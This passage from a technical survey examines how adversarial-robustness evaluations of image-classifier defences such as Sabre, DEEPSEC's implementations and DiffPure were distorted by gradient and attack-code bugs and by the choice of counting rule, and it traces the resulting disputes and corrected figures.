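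Ordinary rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the release used a function named `diff_round`, which was supposed to be differentiable. Let $r(x)$ be the rounded value and $c$ a positive constant, which the code calls the error coefficient. The function then amounts to

$$h(x)=r(x)+c\,\big(r(x)-x\big).$$

Between two jumps $r(x)$ is constant, so only the last term changes with $x$, and the derivative is

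$$\frac{dh}{dx}=-c .$$

The attack therefore receives the gradient $-c\,\frac{dL}{dh}$. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so the size of $c$ makes no difference, but the minus sign reverses every step.

Suppose a pixel has the value 0.35, the budget is 0.3 and $c$ is 0.1 (chosen only for illustration), and the loss rises as $h$ rises. At the start, $h$ is −0.035. The attacker should brighten the pixel to 0.65, where it rounds to 1 and $h$ is 1.035. PGD instead darkens it to 0.05, where $h$ is −0.005. Even a lucky random start at 0.60, which already rounds to 1, does not help, because PGD moves the pixel back below 0.5 and the gain disappears.

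The software library calculates this derivative correctly. Within one stair, darkening the pixel raises $h$ slightly, by 0.03 in the example. But $h$ jumps up by $1+c$ at each boundary and slopes down by $c$ in between, so it rises by 1 over a whole stair. A routine check that moves the pixel by 0.01 and compares the results would usually confirm the slope of −0.1. Checking whether the attack changes the image would also reveal no problem, because the image does change. That check would expose the problem with a plain staircase function, which leaves the image unchanged.

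This time the correction was to add BPDA:

```
x = diff_round(x, decimals)            # release 2
x = BPDA(diff_round)(x, decimals)      # Carlini's correction
```

The forward run still uses the real rounding function, but the backward run now treats its slope as +1 instead of −c. This reverses the direction of every PGD step. The second evaluation had left out this technique of replacing the slope, which had spoiled the first evaluation.

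The corrected attack succeeded on 21% of images, according to Carlini, which is far from the complete failure of the first release. However, the attack success rate against binarisation alone was only 13%, so the remaining robustness probably came from binarisation. Sabre's filtering and reconstruction seem to have added nothing, and may have made the classifier slightly easier to attack.

### Six weeks of correspondence

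Carlini sent Diallo and Patras this second attack in late March 2024. They replied that the second release was also incomplete, and that the fix needed a further adjustment to work on CIFAR-10. That is plausible, because rounding to tenths can do little there. But by Carlini's account, they did not supply code for the adjustment, describe it, or say where the paper covered it.

He emailed them six times over six weeks. He then asked the S&P program chairs for help, but several exchanges with them produced no new information either. He published the first two breaks on 6 May, two weeks before the conference. Several people he respected had tried to talk him out of writing publicly about the case.

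Researchers have little reason to spend this long on one defence. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *AutoAdvExBench* that academics do not usually count breaking an individual defence as a research contribution, so attack papers tend to look for new kinds of failure that affect many defences. Much published code is also hard to test, although Sabre's did run. Carlini, Rando and colleagues started with 211 defence papers that had public code and could run the code for only 46, mostly because of outdated libraries and missing instructions. In his post, Carlini offered to buy dinner for anyone who breaks the next such defence from a top security conference before he does.

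### Release 3: eight levels of colour

Diallo and Patras supplied the adjusted code on 27 May, after the conference. It changed about 300 lines of the repository, and the paper described none of these changes. One of the changed lines rounded inputs to eight levels. The attack supplied with the code left accuracy at 90%.

Carlini commented out the rounding line while the attack generated its images, then restored it to test them. The complete defence misclassified every image, so its accuracy was 0%. This method had failed against some earlier defences. It is cruder than BPDA, which would have kept the rounding in the forward pass.

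Rounding to eight levels removes much of an image's detail but still doesn't stop the attacker. If the levels are evenly spaced, neighbouring ones are about 0.14 apart. At ε = 0.3, an attacker can brighten a black pixel by two levels, whereas binarisation would have kept it black. At ε = 8/255, about 44% of evenly spread colour values are close enough to a boundary to cross it. Many of the changes an attacker finds with the rounding removed therefore survive when it is restored, and some become larger.

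In an update to his post, Carlini wrote that he was tired of the saga and that there was nothing new to learn from the third break.

### Release 4: stepping backwards

The fourth release removed the rounding. Carlini reversed the attack's steps so that they went against the computed gradient, and accuracy fell to 4%. He added this result to the version of his paper dated 1 July.

It is unclear why this worked, since moving against a correct gradient normally makes an attack fail. The reversed attack succeeded on nearly every image, so the computed gradient must have pointed away from the adversarial examples. `diff_round` caused this in the second release, and reversing the steps there would have had the same effect as adding BPDA. The rounding had since been removed, so something else must have reversed the gradient, perhaps a sign error in the new code or another component that sloped one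 way over very small distances and the other way over larger ones.

The 4% is therefore good evidence that the evaluation was wrong, but it does not identify the bug. It is also only an upper bound, because reversing a faulty gradient is unlikely to give the strongest possible attack. A corrected gradient might have reduced the figure to zero.

### Whether rounding was part of Sabre

Diallo and Patras described the rounding in the second release as an omission from the first. They said that the paper had left it out for lack of space, and that this was acceptable because the rounding was not fundamental to the method. Carlini objected that the rounding could not be both unnecessary and an answer to his attack. He said that if Sabre was insecure without it, the paper should have described it.

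On MNIST, binarisation accounts for most or all of the robustness that survived the second break. It is therefore hardly one of the minor settings that authors do leave out of conference papers, although a setting can affect the results without being part of the main idea. The later releases make the explanation for the omission harder to accept, because the third used a different kind of rounding and the fourth used none. The complete defence was therefore not the same across the four releases.

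It is therefore unclear which code produced the published figures. If the original experiments used no rounding, the unnecessary BPDA wrapper can explain why Sabre looked robust, which is Carlini's explanation. If they did use rounding, the robustness that the paper attributes to the filter and the reconstruction network came largely from rounding, which the paper does not mention. Either way, the MNIST results do not support the method as the paper describes it.

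### The authors' replies

One odd result in the paper was that Sabre classified 83% of inputs correctly without an attack and 94% under attack. Diallo and Patras explained that the defence improves accuracy by removing noise from its inputs. Carlini answered that an "attack" which returns the image unchanged would then be stronger than the attacks in the paper. The unaltered image is always within the attacker's budget, so the true robust accuracy could not have been above 83%, even if denoising helped the classifier with some altered images.

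The second release shows one way such a comparison can go wrong. Its rounding was active only when ε was above zero, and it became coarser at 0.08. If an evaluation passes the attacker's budget to the defence each time, it tests one classifier on clean images, a second under small attacks and a third under large ones, so clean and robust accuracy describe different systems. In practice, a defender would also have to choose the rounding without knowing how large a change the attacker will make. It is unknown whether this contributed to the 83% and 94%, because the original experiments may not have used this code.

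Diallo and Patras also disagreed with Carlini about the scope of the threat model and the meaning of "adaptive", but his main results depend little on either question. The first break used ε = 0.3, the standard budget for MNIST, not the extreme budgets at which some of the paper's figures were impossible. The attacks needed very little tailoring to the defence, but they were adaptive by the usual definition. Editing the defence's code was fair because the edits affected only how the attacker searched for images, and a white-box attacker is free to search in any way. The unmodified defence would have misclassified the same images.

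The 1 July 2024 version of Carlini's paper was still the latest a year later. Diallo and Patras appear not to have published a correction or a further reply.

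## Errors in attack code and attack libraries

The mistakes in Sabre's code gave the attack a bad gradient, but mistakes in an attack's own code can also weaken it, even when the gradient is good. Most researchers take their attacks from a library, a published collection of ready-made attack programs, so a mistake in one library can affect many papers.

### The attack loop

Pintor and colleagues describe a general algorithm that covers most gradient-based attacks. For PGD it looks like this:

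```
x = x0 + noise                     # start near the original image x0
repeat n times:                    # stop after n steps
    g = gradient of L(f(x), y) at x
    x = x + alpha * sign(g)        # step
    x = project(x, x0, eps)        # move back into the budget around x0
return x                           # return
```

Each part of an attack can be coded wrongly, including the starting point. Some attacks use a loss that measures how much the network's output on the altered image differs from its output on the original. These attacks need to add noise to the original image before the first step. If the programmer forgets the noise, the difference starts at zero, its smallest possible value, so the gradient is usually zero too and the attack never moves.

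Attack code that leaves out the sign function often takes steps that are too small. Tramèr and colleagues found this error in the evaluation of a defence that detects adversarial images. Pintor and colleagues reproduced that evaluation on 100 images and measured a robust accuracy of 77%, which fell to 1% when they restored the sign function and ran 100 steps instead of 50. They found the same omission in the evaluation of deep neural rejection, a defence that four of them had helped to design. Its accuracy fell from 75% to 3% when they ran more steps and kept the attack from getting stuck in the class for rejected images.

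The projection can use the wrong units. Many programs rescale colour values before passing them to the network, for example by dividing them by 0.25. If the attack works on the rescaled values but still uses ε = 8/255, it can change the original colour values by only 2/255. The attack can also change the image too much if the code projects around the current image instead of `x0`. The budget then limits each step but not the total change, so twenty steps of 2/255 can move a colour value by 40/255, five times the usual limit of 8/255.

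Stopping an attack too early can account for all of a defence's reported robustness. One evaluation of an ensemble, a group of networks that classify together, used ten steps of 0.003 at a budget of 0.031. These steps add up to 0.030, so an attack that starts from the original image cannot reach the edge of the budget. When Pintor and colleagues raised the number of steps to 100, accuracy fell from 48% to 0%.

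### Returning the last point

The final line of the loop returns the image from PGD's last step. PGD may have found an adversarial example earlier and then moved away from it.

Suppose an image has a single pixel of value 0.50, and ε = 0.10. Let the right class lead by $10\,|x-0.555|-0.1$ at pixel value $x$, so the classifier is wrong only between 0.545 and 0.565. PGD starts at 0.47 and takes five steps of 0.04.

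| Step | Pixel value | Lead of the right class | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.47 | 0.75 | right |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.35 | right |
| 2 | 0.55 | −0.05 | wrong |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.25 | right |
| 4 | 0.55 | −0.05 | wrong |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.25 | right |

The steps are too long for the attack to settle in the narrow gap, so it keeps jumping across. The code returns 0.59 and records the image as robust, although the attack found an adversarial example twice. The code would have recorded a success with four or six steps, but another failure with 101.

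Pintor and colleagues found this fault in the PGD code of Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks, which they describe as the four most-used Python libraries for making adversarial examples. The fault hid no successes on an ordinary network or an adversarially trained one, where the attack converged smoothly. But on k-winners-take-all, a defence whose loss jumps with tiny changes to the image, it hid successes on 23% of the images. The original attack had left 67% correctly classified, so keeping the earlier successes would by itself have lowered the figure to about 44%. The fault also hid successes on 12% of the files in an attack on MalConv, a network that detects Windows malware.

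The remedy is to check the classifier's answer after every step and keep an image that it misclassifies. Keeping the image with the highest loss can miss a successful attack. For example, if the network gives the right class a probability of 45% on one image and a wrong class 55%, the cross-entropy loss is 0.80. If the right class gets only 30% on another image but every other class gets less, the loss is 1.20. The second image has the higher loss, although only the first is adversarial.

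Keeping every momentary success can exaggerate how well an attack works against a randomised defence. If a defence misclassifies an image in 5% of runs, code that checks it after each of 100 steps will record at least one mistake 99.4% of the time, even if the attack makes no progress. The code should therefore reclassify the image it kept, using new random numbers. When Pintor and colleagues checked one randomised defence, they found hidden successes on 33% of the images, although the original attack had left only 32% correctly classified. The defence's answers to some images probably changed between the check and the final count.

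AutoAttack has a related fault. When it finds no adversarial example, it returns the original image. This is harmless when the attack runs directly on the model under test, but researchers sometimes make adversarial examples on one model and try them on another. An altered image that fails to fool the first model may still fool the second, but AutoAttack discards it.

Foolbox 3.3.3, CleverHans 4.0.0, ART 1.11.0 and Torchattacks 3.2.6 had faulty PGD code, and it is unclear whether the four libraries have since fixed it. In 2025, Cinà and colleagues still described keeping the best image as an improvement over many existing libraries, without saying which. Pintor and colleagues recommended re-evaluating every defence tested with the faulty code.

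### The same attack in different libraries

Attacks with the same name can give very different results in different libraries. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six libraries and the attacks' original code. It tested all of them with mostly default settings on five CIFAR-10 models, and a smaller selection on four ImageNet models.

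To keep the comparison fair, a wrapper around each model counted its forward and backward passes and stopped the attack from making progress after 2,000 passes per image. The wrapper also saved the best adversarial example the attack found, so the scores were not affected by the bug that made the attack return its last point instead of its best.

They then scored each attack by how small a change it needed. For a given model, let $A_i$ be the area under the curve that shows how robust accuracy falls as the budget grows. A stronger attack has a smaller area. Let $A_*$ be the area for an imaginary attack that matches the best result of any tested attack on every image. If ρ is the model's accuracy on clean images and $\varepsilon_0$ is the budget at which the imaginary attack reduces accuracy to zero, the attack's optimality is

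$$\xi_i=\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A_i}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A_*}.$$

For example, if ρ = 0.9 and $\varepsilon_0$ = 0.1, the area with no successful attack is 0.09. If the best possible area is 0.03 and an attack achieves 0.05, its optimality is 0.04/0.06, or 67%. An attack's overall score is its average optimality over the models.

The widest gap that Cinà and colleagues discuss is for APGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack, which adjusts its own step size. On CIFAR-10, with a limit on the sum of all the changes to an image, it scored 90.9% in its original code and 26% in ART. ART's version usually needed much larger changes, but with no limit on their size it succeeded on 98.8% of images, so the 26% score does not mean that it failed on the other 74%.

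Cinà and colleagues traced the gap to the default number of random starting points, which is five in ART's version of APGD and one in the original. APGD works at a fixed budget, so the benchmark ran it repeatedly at different budgets to find the smallest one that worked. ART's extra starts used up the 2,000 allowed runs before the search could reach the smaller budgets. In an ordinary evaluation without such a cap, five starts would normally make the attack stronger. The two programs may also differ in other ways, because the results list the high-scoring one as APGD-ℓ1, a variant designed for ℓ1 budgets, and ART's as plain APGD.

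A second gap may come from the choice of loss. On ImageNet, with the usual limit on the largest change, APGD scored 97% in the AdvLib library and 39.1% in its original code. AdvLib used a loss that ignores the scale of the network's outputs, while the original used cross-entropy. However, both versions scored about 97.5% on CIFAR-10, so the loss may not explain the whole difference.

Neither loss is always better. When Pintor and colleagues ran APGD against the detector described above, cross-entropy lowered accuracy to 3%, while the scale-free loss left it at 68%.

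Cinà and colleagues also found bugs that made attacks crash. Torchattacks' version of the DeepFool attack could crash on a batch of images because of an invalid label index, and a Foolbox attack crashed during the projection. The original code of another attack crashed unless it had found a misclassified starting point for every image. These crashes are less likely to distort published results than the last-point fault, because they are hard to miss. Some versions of two other attacks computed a gradient in two backward runs when one would do. The gradient was correct, but the extra run left fewer steps within the cap.

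A library can fix a crash for all its users, but no single number of restarts suits every evaluation, so researchers have to report the number they used. The last-point fault is harder to classify. Pintor and colleagues call it an implementation error, although the code follows the usual description of PGD. Their label seems fair for a library used to test defences, since a test should count any adversarial example the attack finds.

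### DEEPSEC's new versions of old attacks

DEEPSEC, the platform that Ling and colleagues presented at S&P in 2019, compared 16 attacks and 13 defences, many of which they rewrote to fit a common interface. Carlini examined four of the attacks and one of the defences in his 2019 critique, and found at least one significant flaw in each.

The simplest attack was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of size ε. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, DEEPSEC reported a success rate of 30.4%. Carlini's version succeeded 66% of the time on the same model. He also ran DEEPSEC's code 16 times and got an average of 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points, so chance cannot explain the gap. The spread is also suspicious, because basic FGSM uses no random numbers. Even drawing a new set of 1,000 images for each run would produce a standard deviation of only about 1.5 points.

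In an early draft of the critique, Carlini reports that he copied DEEPSEC's model into the software that CleverHans uses and ran the CleverHans version of FGSM, which succeeded on 61% of the images. He then gave the attacked images to DEEPSEC's original model, which also misclassified 61%, so an error in copying the model could not explain the higher figure. He had not yet worked out what was wrong with DEEPSEC's code.

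Papernot's few-pixel attack succeeded 76% of the time in DEEPSEC and 95% in CleverHans. DEEPSEC also reported an 82.4% success rate for PGD, while earlier work had reported 100%. The PGD comparison is weaker evidence because the earlier work attacked different networks.

Carlini examined one defence, the adversarial training with PGD of Mądry and colleagues. DEEPSEC trained on a mixture of clean and adversarial images, although the original method uses only adversarial ones. It also used a much smaller network and trained it for 20 passes through the data instead of 83. It ranked a simpler kind of adversarial training above the PGD kind, contradicting earlier work. These changes probably made one of the strongest defences look worse, even though weak attacks had inflated the apparent robustness of defences in general.

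Ling and colleagues replied to Carlini's GitHub issue, *PGD adversarial training implementation is incorrect* (2019). They admitted that they had "carelessly mixed" the two kinds of image and promised to correct the code. But they argued that the mixture should not weaken the defence, because a clean image also lies within the budget. Mądry disagreed in the same thread, saying his group had found that mixing makes models less robust.

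Ling and colleagues said they chose the small network and short training deliberately, to compare all the defences under the same conditions. This is a reasonable aim, but Mądry and colleagues had stressed that their method needs a large network. The experiment shows how the method performs with too little capacity and training, which is a poor basis for ranking it against others. Mądry made a similar point, adding that a comparison with a fixed network would at least need to tune the method's other settings.

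It is unclear whether the promised correction was made. According to Ecosyste.ms' *DEEPSEC*, a record of the code's history, the last change was on 21 May 2019, about two months after the exchange.

A second dispute was over DEEPSEC's practice of making adversarial examples on an undefended network and then testing each defence on those same images. In the discussion under *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner* (2019), Ling and colleagues answered that their paper covered only attackers who are unaware of the defence. They added that adaptive attacks depend on the attacker's skill, and that nobody can prove a particular one is the best.

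That is true, but running an unmodified attack on the defended model takes no special skill, and Ling and colleagues said their code could do this for most of the defences. Carlini mainly objected that the paper drew general conclusions from such a limited test. He reported that a speaker at another security conference had already cited the paper as evidence that existing defences work against white-box attacks.

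### Errors that exaggerate an attack

Replaying images also led DEEPSEC to overstate the strength of LLC, an attack that takes a single step towards the class the network considers least likely. ILLC takes many small steps towards that class. On CIFAR-10, LLC fooled the undefended network on only 134 of 1,000 images, while ILLC fooled it on all 1,000. DEEPSEC tried only the successful images on the defences and calculated each attack's success rate as a share of those. The table shows the results against PGD adversarial training.

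| Attack | Images tried on the defence | Images that fooled it | Success rate in DEEPSEC | Share of all 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLC | 134 | 52 | 38.8% | at least 5.2% |
| ILLC | 1,000 | 163 | 16.3% | 16.3% |

LLC seems more than twice as strong as ILLC in DEEPSEC's figures, but its known success rate across all 1,000 images is 5.2%, less than a third of ILLC's. This rate is a minimum, because DEEPSEC did not report how the defence handled the other 866 images. LLC did not fool even the undefended network on any of these, so it is unlikely to have fooled the defence on the 111 (about 13%) it would need to match ILLC. ILLC was also much stronger in the paper that introduced the two attacks. The same mistake affected most of DEEPSEC's comparison of the two attacks. Carlini notes in his draft that LLC appeared stronger on every model except one, often by more than 20 points.

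Attack code can also overstate success by attacking a weakened copy of the defence, as happened with Carlini's re-implementation of stochastic activation pruning. Published cases of attack code that exceeds its budget seem to be rarer, perhaps because anyone with the images can measure how much they were changed. DEEPSEC may contain one. Its paper gives a CIFAR-10 budget of 0.05 for an attack that adds a random step before FGSM, but the instructions supplied with the code suggest 0.1. If the published results used 0.1, the attack had twice its stated budget and its success rate is probably too high. Carlini's draft records the discrepancy but does not establish which budget Ling and colleagues used.

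## Diffusion purification: a defence re-measured as gradient code was corrected

Several research groups have measured the robustness of the defence DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at the usual budget of 8/255, and their results range from 71% down to 10%. Part of this range comes from errors in the attack's gradient code, and part from a change in what counts as a successful attack.

### Adding noise and removing it

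Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure as a filter that sits in front of an ordinary classifier. It uses a diffusion model, a network that has learned to remove noise from pictures in many small steps. DiffPure first adds random noise $n$ to the incoming image $x$:

$$x_{\text{noisy}}=\sqrt{\alpha}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,n .$$

On CIFAR-10, α is about 0.9. Inside the network, colour values run from −1 to 1, and on that scale the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32, five times the attacker's budget of 0.063. The diffusion model then removes the noise in 100 steps, adding a little fresh noise at each step, and the classifier labels the result. The noise should mask the attacker's change, so that the diffusion model rebuilds the picture without it.

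More noise hides more of the attack but destroys more of the image. In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) measured this on a faster version of DiffPure. When they added noise for 150 steps instead of 100, robust accuracy rose from 42.16% to 49.02%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 92.38% to 87.89%.

DiffPure needs no change to the classifier and no advance knowledge of the attack. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* reported improvements of up to 5.44 percentage points on CIFAR-10 over adversarial training, the leading rival approach.

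### Three ways to compute the gradient

An attacker needs the gradient through all 100 denoising steps. Each step runs a large network, and the software library normally stores that network's intermediate values until backpropagation has used them. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, could fit only 20 steps into 40 gigabytes of graphics memory. The noise adds more computation, because the attack has to average the gradient over many random runs (EOT). Most earlier evaluations of such purifiers had used BPDA, which skips the purifier in the backward pass, but DiffPure keeps about 81% accuracy under BPDA.

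Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which treats denoising as a continuous process governed by a differential equation and finds the gradient by solving a second equation backwards in time. It doesn't store intermediate states, so memory use stays constant however many steps there are. The gradient is exact in theory, but a computer solves both equations in finite steps, so the backward solution can drift from the path the image took.

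Lee and Kim tested the adjoint method on SODEF, a different defence small enough for its gradient to be computed exactly. SODEF kept 57.76% of images correctly classified with the adjoint gradient and 49.28% with the exact gradient. The classifier without SODEF kept 53.69%, so the error in the adjoint gradient had made SODEF appear to improve robustness when it actually reduced it.

For DiffPure, the proposed surrogate process removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, for example ten instead of 100. This shorter process fits in memory, so the library can differentiate it directly. The attacker uses it only to search for images, then tests them on the full defence. The gradient is exact for the shortened process, which closely approximates the full one.

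Checkpointing saves memory without shortening the process. The program keeps only the image at each step and throws away the network's intermediate values. On the way back, it repeats one step at a time to recover them:

```
for t = 100, 99, ..., 1:                      # forwards
    saved[t] = x                              # keep only the image
    x = denoise(x, t, noise[t])
g = gradient of L(f(x), y) at x
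for t = 1, 2, ..., 100:                       # backwards
    x_next = denoise(saved[t], t, noise[t])   # repeat one step
    g = gradient of sum(x_next * g) at saved[t]
```

The last line applies the chain rule to a single step, holding the old g fixed. This gives the full gradient but requires running the denoising twice. The gradient is correct only if each repeated step exactly matches the original.

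### From 71% to 46%

Nie and colleagues attacked DiffPure with AutoAttack, using the adjoint gradient, and reported a robust accuracy of 70.64% with one classifier and 71.29% with a larger one. Lee and Kim attacked it with PGD, using the smaller classifier, and measured 74.38% with the adjoint gradient and 46.84% with the surrogate. An adversarially trained network of the same design scored 66.01%, so DiffPure was ahead of adversarial training under the adjoint gradient but almost 20 points behind under the surrogate.

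Robust accuracy also depended on the attack. With the surrogate gradient, it was 63.60% under AutoAttack, about 17 points higher than under PGD. Lee and Kim therefore recommend PGD with EOT for evaluating diffusion purifiers.

Li and colleagues combined PGD with checkpointing and measured a robust accuracy of 45.83%, apparently with the larger classifier, for which Lee and Kim had found 51.13%. An earlier evaluation with checkpointing had found 53.52%, which Li and colleagues attributed to too few attack steps or too few random runs. They used 200 steps and 20 runs per step, and doubling either number changed the result by less than half a percentage point. Each run has 100 denoising steps, so attacking one image takes 400,000 passes through the diffusion network.

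### One run, any of ten, or a majority

All of these results came from a single random run of the defence on each finished image. But the same image can pass one run and fail the next, so the result depends on how many runs the evaluator makes and how they are counted.

Suppose DiffPure misclassifies a certain image in 20% of runs. With the same image and network, the chance that the defence succeeds depends on how many runs the evaluation uses and how it scores them. It is 80% for a single run, 11% if one mistake in ten runs is enough for the attacker, and 99% if the defence takes a majority vote over ten runs, with ties going to the defender.

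Kaibo Wang and colleagues published the any-of-ten rule in 2024 along with their attack, DiffHammer. They were considering an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly, for example to a login system that blocks the account after ten attempts. By this rule, 36.91% of images withstood PGD and 22.66% withstood DiffHammer. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) kept the rule, rewrote the gradient code and found that 17.19% withstood a standard attack. They argue that even a ten-attempt limit is too generous to the defender, since a spammer can resubmit indefinitely.

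The table lists the main results for DiffPure. For the original evaluation, the number of random runs is the one Kassis and colleagues describe as typical of earlier work.

| Evaluation | Attack and gradient | Random runs averaged per step | Counting rule | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Larger classifier** | | | | |
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack, adjoint | 10–20 | one run | 71.29% |
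| Lee and Kim | PGD, surrogate | 20 | one run | 51.13% |
| Li and colleagues | PGD, checkpointing | 20 | one run | 45.83% |
| DiffHammer | PGD, faulty surrogate | 10 | any of 10 | 36.91% |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, checkpointing | 10 | any of 10 | 17.19% |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, checkpointing | 10 | majority of 10 | 39.45% |
| **Smaller classifier** | | | | |
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack, adjoint | 10–20 | one run | 70.64% |
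| Lee and Kim | PGD, surrogate | 20 | one run | 46.84% |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, checkpointing | 128 | one run | 48.05% |

The counting rule changed between the 71.29% and 17.19% results, so the fall can't be attributed to better gradients alone.

### Five faults in the gradient code

Kassis and colleagues found five problems in earlier gradient code. One was that attacks averaged gradients over too few random runs. Standard attack software did the runs one after another, which was slow, so most evaluators used only 10 to 20. Kassis and colleagues computed the gradient for one image 20 times and found that the results grew more alike as each averaged more runs, up to about 64. But the effect on measured accuracy seems to be small. When Li and colleagues went from 20 runs to 40, accuracy fell only from 45.83% to 45.64%.

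Another fault was in how the checkpointing loop calculated the time `t`. A widely used library for such equations, torchsde, converts the starting time into its own number format and subtracts each time step in that format. Checkpointing code that does the same subtraction with ordinary Python numbers rounds differently, so it gets slightly different times and the repeated steps no longer match the original ones. On one CIFAR-10 image, the resulting error was as large as the correct gradient at DiffPure's usual settings.

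Kassis and colleagues infer that several published results had this fault, since the code behind them probably used torchsde, but they do not show which ones did. The evaluation by Li and colleagues probably did not have the fault, because such a bad gradient could hardly have brought accuracy down to 45.83%.

The noise also has to match when the program repeats a step. In plain DiffPure a mismatch does little harm, because each step just adds its noise to the image, so the noise drops out of the derivative once the program has saved the image. A mismatch does matter for purifiers whose calculations depend on the noise in a more complicated way. The graphics library may also choose a different routine when it repeats a step, but this changed the gradient by less than 0.01%.

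The fourth fault affects guided purifiers, which compare the picture with the original input at every step to keep the two close. The input therefore influences the result both through the noisy image and through each comparison, but the loop above follows only the first path. The comparison is often a gradient, so the attack has to compute a gradient of a gradient, and the usual software discards the information needed for that unless the programmer tells it to keep it. On one test image, the error grew to many times the size of the correct gradient.

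This fault cannot have affected DiffPure's results, because DiffPure has no guidance, but it may explain most of MimicDiffusion's robustness. MimicDiffusion starts from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, so the attack has no meaningful gradient without the guidance path. The original evaluation reported 92.67% robust accuracy. With the missing path restored, accuracy fell to 2.73% when one mistake in 128 runs counted as a successful attack, and to 25.78% under a majority vote. A majority vote is usually harder to attack than a single run, so the change of counting rule cannot explain the drop to 25.78%.

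Kassis and colleagues found the last fault by reading the public code of DiffHammer, which was itself meant to correct earlier evaluations. The code was supposed to use Lee and Kim's surrogate process, which takes the same large steps forwards and backwards. Instead, it ran forwards in steps of 0.01, saved the images, and then repeated the steps from those images at a length of 0.02 when going backwards. In a test on one image, this error, too, was about as large as the correct gradient.

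They checked their own code by comparing every repeated step with the original, and the two matched exactly at all time steps. Any evaluator who uses checkpointing can run the same check.

### Separating the gradient from the counting rule

We can see what the new gradient code changed by comparing results that share a counting rule. The first two rows below use a 2025 evaluation by Yiming Liu and colleagues, which also relied on checkpointing.

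| Counting rule | Earlier code | Kassis and colleagues | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run of the final image | 62.11% (Liu) | 48.05% | 14 points |
| Any of 20 runs of the final image | 56.25% (Liu) | 30.86% | 25 points |
| Any of 10 runs after each step | 36.91% (DiffHammer) | 17.19% | 20 points |

The second row is the fairest comparison because Kassis and colleagues tried to repeat Liu's procedure with their own gradient. In the third row, both the code and the attack changed, with AutoAttack replacing PGD.

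The first row is weaker evidence than it looks. Liu's 62.11% came from AutoAttack and is close to the 63.60% that Lee and Kim got from the same attack with a different gradient. Lee and Kim then reached 46.84% by switching to PGD, so some of the 14 points may reflect how each group ran AutoAttack. *DiffAttack* (2023), which added a loss on the intermediate images, reached a similar 46.88%. The new code therefore did not beat the best earlier results under one-run counting, but it came within about a point of them using ten attack steps, compared with Lee and Kim's 200.

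Kassis and colleagues' table lists Lee and Kim's result as 48.28%, just above their own 48.05%. Lee and Kim reported 46.84% with a standard deviation of 1.44, and the table's figure is the sum of those two numbers. Their reported mean is below 48.05%.

An appendix to *DiffBreak* shows the effect of the counting rule with the gradient code held fixed. On the larger classifier, accuracy fell from 35.16% when the attacker had one run to 17.19% with ten. With 128 runs it was 17.58%, which differs from the ten-run result by one image out of 256.

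The larger classifier's fall from 71.29% to 17.19% has three parts. The first drop, about 25 points, came when Li and colleagues replaced the adjoint gradient and AutoAttack, with one-run counting before and after. The last 18 points came from allowing ten runs instead of one. The 11 points in between, from 45.83% to 35.16%, are harder to assign. Better gradients may explain them, but Kassis and colleagues also used a different success rule. Their protocol tests the image after each of up to 100 attack steps and stops at the first success, so even the "one run" result seems to give the attacker up to 100 chances.

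With ten runs after each step, the attacker gets up to 1,000 chances, so even an image that the defence rarely misclassifies is likely to count as a success. This reasonably models an attacker who can keep submitting new versions, but it does not measure how often the final image would fool the defence.

The any-of-ten results also lack a useful control, which is clean accuracy under the same rule. Kassis and colleagues measured clean accuracy with a single run and got 89.06%. If mistakes were equally likely on every image, only 31% of images would be classified correctly in all ten runs, even without an attack. The mistakes are probably concentrated on a few difficult images, so the true figure should be much higher. Without that figure, we cannot say how much of the fall to 17.19% is due to the attack and how much to the defence's ordinary mistakes.

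Lee and Kim, and Li and colleagues, confirmed the first part of the drop in DiffPure's measured robustness. They used different methods to get the gradient, and both groups found that the adjoint evaluation had overstated robustness by at least 20 points. The 17.19% figure and the tests of the individual faults are Kassis and colleagues' own, and most of those tests used a single image.

Kassis and colleagues also argue that attacks designed specially for diffusion purifiers are unnecessary once the gradient is correct, but their data support this only in part. Under majority voting, DiffHammer's method with corrected gradients reduced robust accuracy to 38.28%, barely below the standard attack's 39.45%. Under the any-of-ten rule, however, it reduced robust accuracy to 10.16%, against 17.19% for the standard attack. They attribute such differences to random variation, but the second gap is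 18 images out of 256, which is larger than sampling error would usually produce.

### Majority voting and newer purifiers

Kassis and colleagues suggest that defenders run the purifier several times and take a majority vote. DiffPure correctly classified 39.45% of attacked images with ten runs and 47.72% with 128, even though the attack also averaged its gradient over 128 runs. Clean accuracy rose too, from 89.06% to 92.19%. Purifying an image on one graphics processor took 5.3 seconds for a single run, 6.5 for ten and 26.5 for 128.

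Lee and Kim had tried the same idea in 2023 and found that it improved clean accuracy but left robust accuracy roughly unchanged. The two results may not conflict, because Lee and Kim tested only the final image, whereas voting in the later experiment also removed one-off chance errors that an attack can pick up before reaching the final image.

A second attack in *DiffBreak* defeats the vote, leaving DiffPure with about 3% accuracy under a vote over 128 runs. It makes smooth changes that spread over neighbouring pixels, which the added noise hides less well. The attack limits the change by a measure of visual similarity instead of a cap on each colour value, so it shows a real weakness but does not test the claim about 8/255.

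Defenders of purification can also point out that it is less tied to one kind of attack. Li and colleagues found that the fast version of DiffPure had 42.2% robust accuracy at the usual budget, below the 64% to 71% of adversarially trained networks. When they limited the total change to the image instead, DiffPure had 44.3% and the other networks had no more than about 12%. Those networks had trained only against the usual kind of attack.

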